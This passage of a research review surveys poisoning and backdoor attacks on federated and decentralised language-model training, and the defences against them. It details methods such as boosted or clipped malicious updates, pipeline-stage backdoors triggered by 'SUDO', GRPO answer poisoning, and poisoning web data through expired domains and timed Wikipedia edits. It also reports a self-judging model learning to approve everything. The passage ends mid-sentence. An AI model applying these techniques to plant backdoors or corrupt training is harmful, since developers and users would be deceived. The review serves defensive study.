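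Without a defence, the attack's success depended mostly on the share of malicious clients. The researchers compared shares of 3.3% (one attacker in every round) and 0.33% (one every ten rounds), and concluded that the attack weakens once the share falls below 1%. The attack also became harder as it targeted more people's handwriting.

They then tested norm clipping against an attacker who knows the limit $M$. The attacker multiplies its update by 30 before sending it, so it must first keep the update no longer than $M/30$. To do this, it trains for a while, shortens the update to that length, and repeats, a method called projected gradient descent. A limit of 5 didn't stop the backdoor, but a limit of 3 did, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the stricter limit left nearly all of them unchanged. Adding a little random noise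 to the aggregate also made the limit of 5 more effective.

Clipping worked less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced the digit experiment, in which clipping at 5 with added noise cut backdoor accuracy from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, clipping left backdoor accuracy at 60% to 70%. On tweet sentiment classification, backdoor accuracy was 43% with clipping alone and 35% with clipping and noise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tried clipping and noise on word prediction. Their backdoor survived if the attacker controlled at least 5% of a round's clients, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

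#### The reply from rare inputs

Wang and colleagues replied in 2020 that these defences fail against backdoors on rare inputs. One of their experiments closely resembles that of Sun and colleagues. It has the same number of clients, both in total and per round, and the attacker again wants the model to read 7s as 1s. But Wang and colleagues took their 7s from old Swedish church records, in handwriting that no honest client's data contained.

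The experiments used photographs, digits and tweets, with one attacker every ten rounds. An attacker who used projected gradient descent and tuned the length of its update got past clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that averages several selected updates) and a rule based on a geometric median. Krum strengthened the attack because it sometimes discarded every honest update and kept the malicious one.

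An attacker who could only supply false data did less well. On photographs, its updates got past clipping and the geometric median but not Krum or Multi-Krum, because training on the poisoned data produced unusually long updates that the attacker couldn't shorten. On tweets, they got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. Write access to the update therefore helps even an attacker who doesn't boost, because the attacker can shorten the update.

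Wang and colleagues also proved that short backdoors can exist. Many models misclassify an input after a small, deliberate change to it, known as an adversarial example. If changes of size $\varepsilon$ are enough to fool the model on each of $k$ target inputs, then under mild conditions there is a change to one layer's weights $W$ that plants a backdoor on all of them, with

$$\|W-W'\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}.$$

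Here $\rho$ measures how distinct the layer's responses to the examples are. The altered layer responds to each unaltered target as the original layer would to that target's adversarial version, and it responds to ordinary examples as before. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not that an attacker with few clients can get the global model to reach them.

Defences that reject unusual updates can also harm honest clients. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, Krum never selected their updates, and Multi-Krum did so only when several of these clients took part in the same round. In another test, an honest client had 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the global model recognised those planes poorly. Adding enough noise could also stop the backdoor, but it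 lowered accuracy on Southwest planes more than on other images.

The papers by Sun and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Clipping stopped a backdoor on handwriting that honest clients could also have, while the backdoor that survived was on inputs that honest clients did not have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second kind affects fewer people, but add that those people may belong to minorities whom models already serve badly.

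### Attacks inside the honest spread

Honest updates differ from one another, and a robust rule has to tolerate that. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack that uses this tolerance to disrupt training or to plant a backdoor. In the disruptive version, as Shejwalkar and colleagues summarise it, the attacker takes the average $\bar\delta$ of the honest updates it can see and their standard deviation $\sigma$ in each parameter, and sends

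$$\delta_a=\bar\delta+z\,\sigma.$$

The attacker calculates $z$ from the numbers of honest and malicious clients. In the five-client example, the honest average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.34, so $z=0.5$ gives an update of 0.07, well inside the honest range.

The malicious update gets past distance checks because it is only $z\|\sigma\|$ from the average of the honest updates, while the honest updates are about $\|\sigma\|$ from it. If $z$ is less than 1, the malicious update is closer to that average than most honest ones are. The malicious clients' deviations add up because they are all the same, while the honest clients' deviations point in different directions and largely cancel out.

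In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tailored the attack to the server's rule. Their attacker pushes each parameter against the direction in which honest training is moving it, and searches for a push that still gets past the rule. They attacked four robust methods this way. They also adapted two defences against data poisoning. One helped in some cases, but neither was effective enough in others.

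These attacks showed that a proof of robustness doesn't guarantee that a rule will work well in practice. But tests of such attacks typically used 50 to 100 clients, at least 20% of them malicious.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who included researchers at Google, argued that such shares are unrealistic. Rewriting the updates a phone sends requires deep access to its operating system, and they put the price of a suitable phone at about $25. A quarter of the roughly one billion phones with Gboard installed, or 250 million, would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes, and anyone who controlled that many people's phones could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach many phones, but could probably also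 reach the server.

They sort attackers by whether the attacker can rewrite updates or only data, can see the global model, and acts once or continually. They reject six of the eight combinations. Two are impossible because anyone who can rewrite updates can also see the model. Three more are implausible because an attacker who can see the model has no reason to settle for false data or a single intervention. The sixth is rejected because a data poisoner would have to adapt continually to a model it can't see. This leaves the two attackers described earlier, the intruder with up to 0.01% of clients and the data poisoner with up to 0.1%.

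At $25 each, the intruder's 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million. That is a lot for a criminal gang but not for a government, so the limit affects whether an attack is worthwhile more than whether it is possible.

#### Results with plain averaging

The experiments used three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters, 34,000 clients), CIFAR-10 (1,000 clients) and Purchase (shopping records, 5,000 clients). Data poisoners changed labels. Intruders trained the model to make more errors, then scaled the update as far as the server's rule allowed. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies for federated averaging with no defence:

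| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Model poisoning did more damage than data poisoning on every dataset, with a tenth as many clients. The difference was largest on Purchase, where model poisoning caused a drop of 9 percentage points and data poisoning 0.1. However, the FEMNIST figures in a later section of the paper are about 5 points for data poisoning and about 2 for model poisoning. This reverses the order, so the size of the gap on that dataset is uncertain.

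Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in production. They attribute this to the server sampling so few clients that most rounds include no attacker. On FEMNIST, with 50 clients sampled per round and 0.01% of all clients malicious, an attacker would take part in about one round in 200, or two to three rounds out of 500.

That conclusion seems too generous to plain averaging. The researchers report the model's highest accuracy in any round. They also note that a single malicious update can ruin the model when boosting is unlimited. The reported figure may therefore largely describe the model before the attacker first took part. A provider could restore a saved earlier version, but training would still have stopped working. The smaller simulations are also hard to interpret, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. According to the paper, real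 systems may select up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, an attacker with 0.01% of clients would be present in about 39% of rounds.

#### Results with simple defences

The evidence for norm clipping is much stronger. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared it with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. When up to 1% of clients were malicious, far above the shares they consider realistic, the attacks generally reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point under all three rules. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending malicious updates, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five percentage points under clipping.

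Clipping also needs less computation. It measures each update once, while Krum and Multi-Krum compare every pair of updates. For 5,000 clients, that means about 12.5 million comparisons of entire models. Some robust rules reduce accuracy even when no one is attacking. On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum reached 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but the original Krum reached only 46.9%.

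Capping each client's data also helped. In the plain averaging results, poisoned clients held 20,000 to 50,000 examples each, while honest clients held about 20 to 50. When the researchers limited a poisoned client to 100 times the honest average, data poisoning had a negligible effect under any of the robust rules. Attackers who used a substitute model to choose false labels also did less damage if they guessed the global model's architecture wrong.

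In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) got similar results for detectors of spam text messages and Android malware, even with larger shares of malicious clients. Data poisoning by up to 5% of clients lowered accuracy by at most 0.14%. Model poisoning by up to 1% lowered it by at most 1.52%, and the trimmed mean reduced that loss to 0.09%.

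#### Why the results don't extend to backdoors

All these results concern general damage, where an attacker tries to make the model worse at everything. The attacker then has to outweigh the updates that honest clients send in every round, and clipping leaves a small group of attackers too weak to do that. Honest updates counteract a backdoor on rare inputs much less. Shejwalkar and colleagues write in their appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a system with state-of-the-art defences, whereas label flipping aimed at general damage has no effect even on an unprotected system. Their measurements also wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because it would hardly change overall accuracy.

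Their estimates of how many clients an attacker can control do apply to backdoors, because breaking into a phone takes the same effort whatever the attacker wants. Sun and colleagues found that replacement attacks weaken when the attacker has less than 1% of clients, and 1% of Gboard's clients would be ten million phones. A backdoor on common inputs therefore looks impractical at that scale.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, backdoors on rare inputs succeeded even when an attacker took part only once in 100 rounds. With ten clients per round, that is 0.1% of all participants, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a data poisoner. When Wang and colleagues tested defences, they used an attacker every ten rounds, or 1% of participants in the photograph and tweet experiments. Neither team tested rare-input backdoors against clipping with 0.01% of clients malicious, so the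 most relevant case for a large phone network remains open.

### The dispute in 2026

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) answers the objection about cost by removing the need for attackers to coordinate. In earlier attacks, malicious clients shared their honest updates and agreed on what to send. This requires a control server, which security software may detect and whose failure can stop the whole attack. In XFED, the malware on each phone works without contacting other infected phones or knowing the server's aggregation rule.

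Each malicious client computes an honest update, then adds a push in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the push on how much the global model has changed in past rounds, which it can observe without help. For each parameter, it takes the median of these changes and adds a multiple, four by default, of their typical deviation from that median. If a parameter has changed by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.2 and the typical deviation is 0.1, which gives 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. One unusual round, such as the 0.9, barely affects the estimate. The estimates for all parameters form a vector, whose length sets the size of the push.

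With 20% of clients malicious, the version of XFED that the researchers highlight caused these losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Server's rule | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 |

FLTrust did best because the server keeps its own small, clean dataset, computes an update from it, and gives little weight to clients whose updates point in a different direction. Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning is supposed to work without the server holding any client data. But a provider could often collect a few examples from volunteers or its own staff, so this objection matters more for hospital records than for photographs of clothes.

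XFED shows that attackers can get past several robust rules without coordinating, but it gives weaker evidence that the attack is practical. The main results assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which for Gboard would be 200 million phones. Mouri and colleagues point to malware campaigns that spread without central control, but the attacker would still have to infect each phone and gain enough access to rewrite its updates. On MNIST, Mouri and colleagues varied the share from 1% to 30%, and even 1% is a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for intruders. The main comparison omits plain norm clipping, the defence that did so well in the earlier study. XFED, too, aims at general damage.

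Recent defences also use a trusted reference. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who decide in each round whether to poison or behave honestly. Many older rules assume a fixed share of malicious updates, so they discard honest updates in rounds with few attackers and admit malicious ones when many attackers act at once. In EnCAgg, the server has at least two clients it knows are honest. It reduces each update to the two dimensions in which the updates differ most, then groups nearby points, using the distance between two trusted clients to decide what counts as near. A second model generates artificial points at the edge of the honest group to bring in honest clients whose unusual data had left them outside it.

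Zhang and colleagues report that EnCAgg beat other defences on two image datasets and one news recommendation dataset, with both low and high shares of malicious updates. The method needs to see individual updates, so it can't run where secure aggregation hides them. Clipping could work with secure aggregation if each client proved cryptographically that its update was within the limit, but Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that doing this efficiently was still a research problem. EnCAgg is also designed against attacks that do general damage to the model. A backdoor on a few rare inputs might not show up in the two dimensions that vary most.

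Much of the disagreement comes from researchers testing different attacks under different conditions. In their survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) say that inconsistent datasets, attack settings and measures make methods hard to compare. Shared benchmarks now exist. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2025) brings more than 32 attacks and defences into one open-source framework and covers both data and model poisoning, which most earlier work evaluated separately. *BackFed* (2025) is a similar framework for backdoors, to which researchers can add new attacks and defences.

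## Shared training of language models

Strangers can now train a large language model together over the internet, and what a dishonest participant can do depends on how the group divides the work. In data parallelism, each participant holds the whole model and trains it on a share of the data. In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds a few of the model's layers, and every batch of text passes through all participants in turn. Groups that use reinforcement learning can instead share only the answers their models write.

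| What participants share | What a malicious one sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The whole model, its share of the data, sometimes everyone's updates | Its own update |
| Layers (middle of the pipeline) | Its own layers and the numbers that pass through them | Its layers' weights and whatever it passes on |
| Answers | Its own model, the questions and everyone's answers | Its own answers, sometimes its choice of questions |

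### Whole copies of the model

Data parallelism works much like federated averaging, but with far more powerful computers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which anyone with suitable hardware, typically eight or more high-end GPUs, could help train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant took 30 training steps on its assigned text and uploaded a compressed update. Each round, the system selected some of these updates and averaged them with equal weights, which diluted any malicious update as in federated learning.

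Boosting an update had little effect, because the system scaled updates relative to their median length. The system also tested some participants each round by measuring the model's loss on small batches of text before and after applying their update. An update that reduced the loss more on random text than on the participant's assigned text received a negative score, which discouraged participants from copying each other's work.

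The loss test resembles the accuracy check of Bhagoji and colleagues, and an update that combines honest training with a backdoor could probably pass the loss test too. Participants also download each other's selected updates, so an attacker can study individual honest updates from earlier rounds instead of estimating their sum.

Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can create another vulnerability. Participants leave the model's large weight matrices unchanged and train two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the change to the weights. Some systems check and average $A$ and $B$ separately. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) exploit this by using pairs of matrices that look normal individually but have a malicious product.

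For example, suppose an honest participant sends $A=(1,0)$ and $B=(0,1)^\top$. The product $AB$ is 0, so the weight doesn't change. An attacker who sends the same $A$ with $B=(1,0)^\top$ changes the weight by 1, although both of its matrices have the same norm as the honest participant's.

On LLaMA-13B, the attack lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with reference answers, from 0.83 to 0.71, while the answers stayed fluent. Dong and colleagues call the vulnerability irreducible, but it depends on the server's choice to check the matrices separately. The server could find the size of the product cheaply from

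$$\|AB\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}\big((A^\top A)(BB^\top)\big),$$

where both matrices in brackets are small. This would catch an unusually large product, but not a malicious one of ordinary size.

### Attacks from one stage of a pipeline

In a pipeline, the first participant turns text into activations, the numbers that a layer outputs. Each later participant, or stage, runs these through its own layers and passes the result on. The last stage computes the loss, and gradients then travel back through the pipeline so that each stage can update its layers.

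A participant that trains a middle stage of the model receives activations instead of text, but it can often reconstruct the text from them. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) ran public text through the public base model and trained a second model to turn the activations back into text. Fine-tuning changes activations little, especially in the early layers, so the second model also worked on the victim's private data. When the victim was fine-tuning GPT2-XL, an attacker at the third of six stages recovered 62% of the email addresses in a private dataset without error. This attacker can read much of the training data but can't alter the dataset.

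An attacker who trains some of the model's layers has more direct power over the model. If the group runs only one pipeline, nobody else trains those layers, and their weights go into the finished model without averaging, so the attacker doesn't need boosting to overcome dilution. The group also can't check the attacker's output against a peer's, because the stages before and after it compute different things. In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) call this problem a "lack of comparable values".

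Lu and colleagues tested simple attacks in which a stage reversed the sign of its activations or sent random noise instead of gradients. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Reversing activations in 70% of training iterations raised the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text from 40 to 2,504. Reversing them in 30% raised it only to 56, and some other attacked models did better than the clean ones. The researchers suspect that their clean models had overfitted, which makes the weaker attacks hard to assess. Someone monitoring the loss would notice the strong attacks.

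#### Planting a backdoor through one stage

A backdoor can leave the loss almost unchanged. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first backdoor attack on a pipeline. The attacker controls one intermediate stage, but not the data or the rest of the model, and wants the finished model to answer harmful requests when the prompt ends with the word "SUDO".

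The attacker prepares before the shared training starts. It downloads the same public base model as the group, freezes every layer outside its own stage $a$, and trains that stage on a public set of harmful requests. The examples teach the model to comply when the trigger is present and refuse otherwise. The attacker then subtracts the original weights of its stage from the new ones:

$$\tau=\theta^{\text{backdoored}}_a-\theta^{\text{base}}_a.$$

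During the group's supervised fine-tuning, the attacker takes part normally but adds a tenth of this difference to its weights every 25 steps:

$$\theta_a\leftarrow\theta_a+0.1\,\tau.$$

It finishes adding the difference at step 250 of 750, after ten additions. The attack relies on the backdoor still working after the other stages have changed slightly, which is more likely when starting from the same base model.

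The researchers tested the attack on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, split into four stages, while the group fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. With the trigger, the finished model answered 94% of unsafe requests, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without the attack. The attack hardly changed the validation loss.

Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model 500 steps of safety training, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe requests. When the attacker had instead added the whole difference at the start of fine-tuning, the same safety training erased the backdoor. The gradually added backdoor may have survived because the attack finished later, which left fewer ordinary training steps to weaken it. Adding the change in small pieces may also have let the other stages adjust to it.

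The 60% figure comes from one small model and fairly gentle safety training, which used a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate. A developer who trained for longer or searched for triggers might remove more of the backdoor. The attacker also has to know which layers it will hold, although it could prepare a separate $\tau$ for each possible stage. The attack still requires much less access than control of the whole training process, and the attacker doesn't need to see the finance data.

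Many larger systems combine the two kinds of parallelism by running several pipelines side by side, so that several workers hold the same layers and average their parameter gradients. An attacker who changed only its own copy would again have its update diluted and need to boost it, and a defender could compare that update with those of the other workers at the same stage. Ersoy and colleagues don't test this case.

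### Checking what passes between stages

With a single pipeline, the group can do the work twice and compare the results. In a defence by Lu and colleagues, each stage also keeps a copy of the previous stage's layers, repeats that stage's computation and raises an alarm if the results differ. This should also catch secretly altered weights, provided that the copy learns only from honest updates. However, a group that duplicates all the work trains at half the speed.

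*SENTINEL*, by Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), avoids the duplication. It requires several workers at each stage and puts trusted computers, called verifiers, between the stages. All activations and gradients pass through a verifier, which keeps a moving average of what the workers at stage $s$ have sent. For activations, the average is

$$m_t^{(s)}=0.9\,m_{t-1}^{(s)}+0.1\,\bar h_t^{(s)},$$

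where $\bar h_t^{(s)}$ is the mean of the current activations from that stage. The verifier measures how far each worker's output is from the previous average in four ways, including the average size of the differences and the share of numbers with the opposite sign.

SENTINEL then compares these distances with recent honest ones. If the median distance was 10 and the middle half lay between 9 and 11, the usual statistical rule would flag distances of 7 or less and 13 or more, which differ from the median by at least 1.5 times the width of that range. SENTINEL adjusts this multiple during training to keep false alarms rare. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is extreme, and forgives one violation after 100 clean steps.

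A false activation also distorts the output of every honest stage after it, so when a verifier flags a worker, it signals later verifiers to ignore anomalies in that batch. During the backward pass, the affected workers receive an average of past gradients instead of the corrupted ones.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 16 stages of eight workers each, two of them malicious. Without an attack, the final validation loss was 3.82.

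| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros as activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations with subtle noise | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients with subtle noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with 10% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined training but missed some weaker ones. The researchers describe the harm from missed attacks as limited, which is fair compared with a collapsed run, but a loss of 3.98 instead of 3.82 means about 18% higher perplexity. Results were less consistent on larger models. SENTINEL caught 69% of attackers on a four-billion-parameter model, and in one test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, more than 60% of the workers it flagged were honest.

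#### What SENTINEL assumes

The method requires honest verifiers, honest workers at the first and last layers, and a warm-up period with no attackers, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the organiser of a run already controls the computers that route data between stages and can use them as verifiers. In most tests, only some of the attackers acted at once. False alarms rose sharply when more than 60% of the attackers coordinated.

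Fewer than half the workers at each stage may be malicious. If the organiser assigns workers to $p$ stages at random, with $d$ workers each, the paper proves that this holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ when the total number of attackers $b$ satisfies

$$b\le\frac{dp}{2}-p\sqrt{\frac d2\ln\frac p\epsilon}.$$

For 16 stages of 100 workers each, the formula allows 528 attackers among the 1,600 workers with 95% confidence. The experiment had 16 stages of eight workers each, and at that size the formula's right-hand side is negative, so it provides no guarantee. The researchers avoided this problem by placing the same number of attackers at every stage.

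Backdoors are outside SENTINEL's scope, and the attack by Ersoy and colleagues shows why SENTINEL would have difficulty detecting them. The attacker sends the true output of its altered layers, and the training text presumably never contains the trigger, so the activations that would reveal the backdoor don't pass through a verifier during training. The gradual change in the weights might still shift ordinary activations enough to be detected. SENTINEL did detect attackers who imitated its moving average and slowly pushed their output in one direction, but those attackers wanted to disrupt training and weren't trying to preserve normal behaviour.

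Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that undetected tampering leaves training close to a solution, at a distance that depends on the detection threshold. This limits damage to the training process but doesn't rule out a backdoor, which may need only a small change in the weights. The proof also doesn't cover workers who submit false parameter gradients when averaging with others at the same stage. Defending against them requires robust aggregation, and SENTINEL still worked when the researchers added it.

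### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Participants in reinforcement learning can share text instead of updates or activations. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) study groups that use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that compares several answers to the same question. Each participant generates some answers, shares them, and trains its own model on everyone's answers. The attacker doesn't directly change other participants' weights, but can get honest participants to train their models on its text.

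GRPO first gives each answer a reward $r_i$, often 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. It then calculates an advantage from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards in the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

When an answer has a positive advantage, training makes every token in it more likely. If an attacker writes a correct solution and inserts "All hail to the thief" at the start, the reward for the correct result also reinforces the phrase. It reinforces a false reasoning step too, as long as the final result is correct.

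#### Why a minority can have so much influence

Suppose a share $p$ of the answers are poisoned and correct, and all the others are wrong. Then $\mu=p$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The combined push from the poisoned answers is their share times their advantage:

$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This combined weight peaks at 0.5 when half the answers are poisoned, but is still 0.43 when a quarter are and 0.22 when 5% are. Dilution is much weaker than in plain averaging, where 5% of equal updates would have a combined weight of 0.05. The attacker can't scale up an answer the way it could scale up an update, but the formula has a similar effect because it gives correct answers a larger advantage when they are rare.

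The attacker loses influence as the honest models improve. If half of the honest answers are also correct, the push from the poisoned answers, still a quarter of the total, falls from 0.43 to 0.19. The correct honest answers also reinforce unpoisoned wording.

An attacker who chooses the questions can avoid competing with honest answers. In what the researchers call horizontal training, everyone answers the same questions, so poisoned answers compete with honest ones. In vertical training, each participant chooses its own questions and writes the whole group of answers. An attacker can then fill half the group with poisoned correct solutions and the other half with gibberish, which gives the poisoned solutions a high advantage however good the other models are. In the experiments, when the share of malicious answers was very low, horizontal attacks failed but vertical attacks lost little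 of their effect.

#### Success rates and defences

The main experiments had four participants, one of them malicious, and used models with 1.5 billion parameters. The success rates below are for the honest participants' models.

| Behaviour the attacker wanted | Result within 100 iterations |
|---|---|
| Insert a fixed phrase | Almost 100%, after about 40 iterations |
| Calculate 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 as 5 | About 90% |
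| Import the attacker's code library | Over 50% |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled |

These behaviours need no trigger, so anyone reading the answers could easily notice the fixed phrase. The code library is more worrying, because the attacker could add malicious functions to it after the model's release. Withholding the correct answers from participants didn't help in the tests with the fixed phrase and long answers. The attacker instead generated several solutions and used the most common result, which was often right.

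Comparing each contribution with those of peers works for many federated updates but is risky here, because a filter that discarded answers with unusually high rewards would remove the rare successes that a weak model most needs to learn from. Blagoev and colleagues therefore tested two defences that inspect the text of the answers.

In the first defense, each honest participant runs a received answer through its own model and checks whether every token is among the 50 most likely at that point. This check takes little compute and stopped the fixed phrase and the code library. It missed the false arithmetic, because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =", and the long answers, which the attacker had taken from the model itself. If all participants ran identical models, published their random seeds and could reproduce each other's computations exactly, they could verify every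 answer by generating it again. This would allow the same exact comparison that a pipeline gets from duplicated work, but it isn't possible when participants train different models.

The second defence uses a separate 14-billion-parameter model to judge each answer, and gives no reward to any it classifies as malicious. It stopped the phrase and library attacks. The false arithmetic spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. The long answers got through again, and the researchers suggest limiting the length of answers for each task.

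In a separate test, the judge accepted fewer than 4% of poisoned answers with the phrase or the false arithmetic, but it also rejected about a quarter of good honest ones. A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. One with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of answers containing the phrase, often because it didn't treat the phrase as irrelevant. When the model being trained served as its own judge, it learned to approve everything because it received no reward for catching poison. None of the attackers tried to deceive the judge, for example by adding text to persuade it to accept an answer.

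## Attackers who can only add training data

An attacker who can only add training data has no equivalent of boosting, and each document must get past the developer's filters. Even so, a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Backdoors that make an AI agent take a harmful action have needed far more documents.

### Getting poison into web data

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed the attacker could already alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an outsider to do this.

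One way to add training data is to buy domains listed in an image dataset that consists only of web addresses and captions. Developers often download the images years after someone compiled the list, and by then some of the domains have expired. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, so they have to look for image addresses whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) hosted on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. A similar attack made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

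The second way exploits the snapshots of Wikipedia that many developers train on. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a particular one. The attacker has to edit the article before then, but late enough that volunteers are unlikely to revert the change first. With the best timing, an attacker could have gotten malicious edits into the snapshot copies of an estimated 6.5% of English articles. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing would lower this figure.

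Both attacks have fairly simple countermeasures. The publisher of a list can include a cryptographic hash of each image, which works as a fingerprint and lets downloaders discard any file that has changed. Six of the datasets in the study now include hashes. However, this check also discards images that changed for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Wikipedia could visit articles in random order when it makes a snapshot, or wait a day and apply any reversions before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none.

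#### Comments on other people's websites

Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, and Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies an attacker who uses software to post comments on many websites.

A comment reaches the training corpus only if the page accepts comments, the software that extracts text keeps the comment, and the page passes the developer's filters. Using pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, the researchers estimated these probabilities at 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%:

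$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013.$$

An attempt to poison a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus.

The filters evaluate whole pages, so a comment usually survives or is removed with the page around it. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds to get them past the filters, but the survival rate didn't rise significantly.

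If an attacker looked for pages with comment sections first, about 4% of the comments would survive instead of 0.13%, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough to poison 250 pages. But the 3.4% includes pages that require an account, and in a separate count only 23% of pages with comment systems accepted comments without one. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, because the researchers inserted their comments into stored copies of pages rather than posting on live sites.

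Buying adverts doesn't get poisoned text into training data crawled from the web. More than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl contained no text adverts, because a browser fetches the advert only after it loads the page, and Common Crawl doesn't run the page's code. Crawlers that do run the code usually find the advert inside a separate frame, whose text they don't extract.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison much more reliably than others. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger string in 6.7%, but a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects best against backdoors that depend on an exact string.

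### Counting documents instead of shares

Researchers have usually expressed the amount of poison an attacker can add to pretraining data as a share of the corpus. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share would require more poison as models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share.

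The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, making 72 models in total. They inserted the poisoned documents at random points in training.

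The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

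The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 600-million-parameter model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model on about 260 billion:

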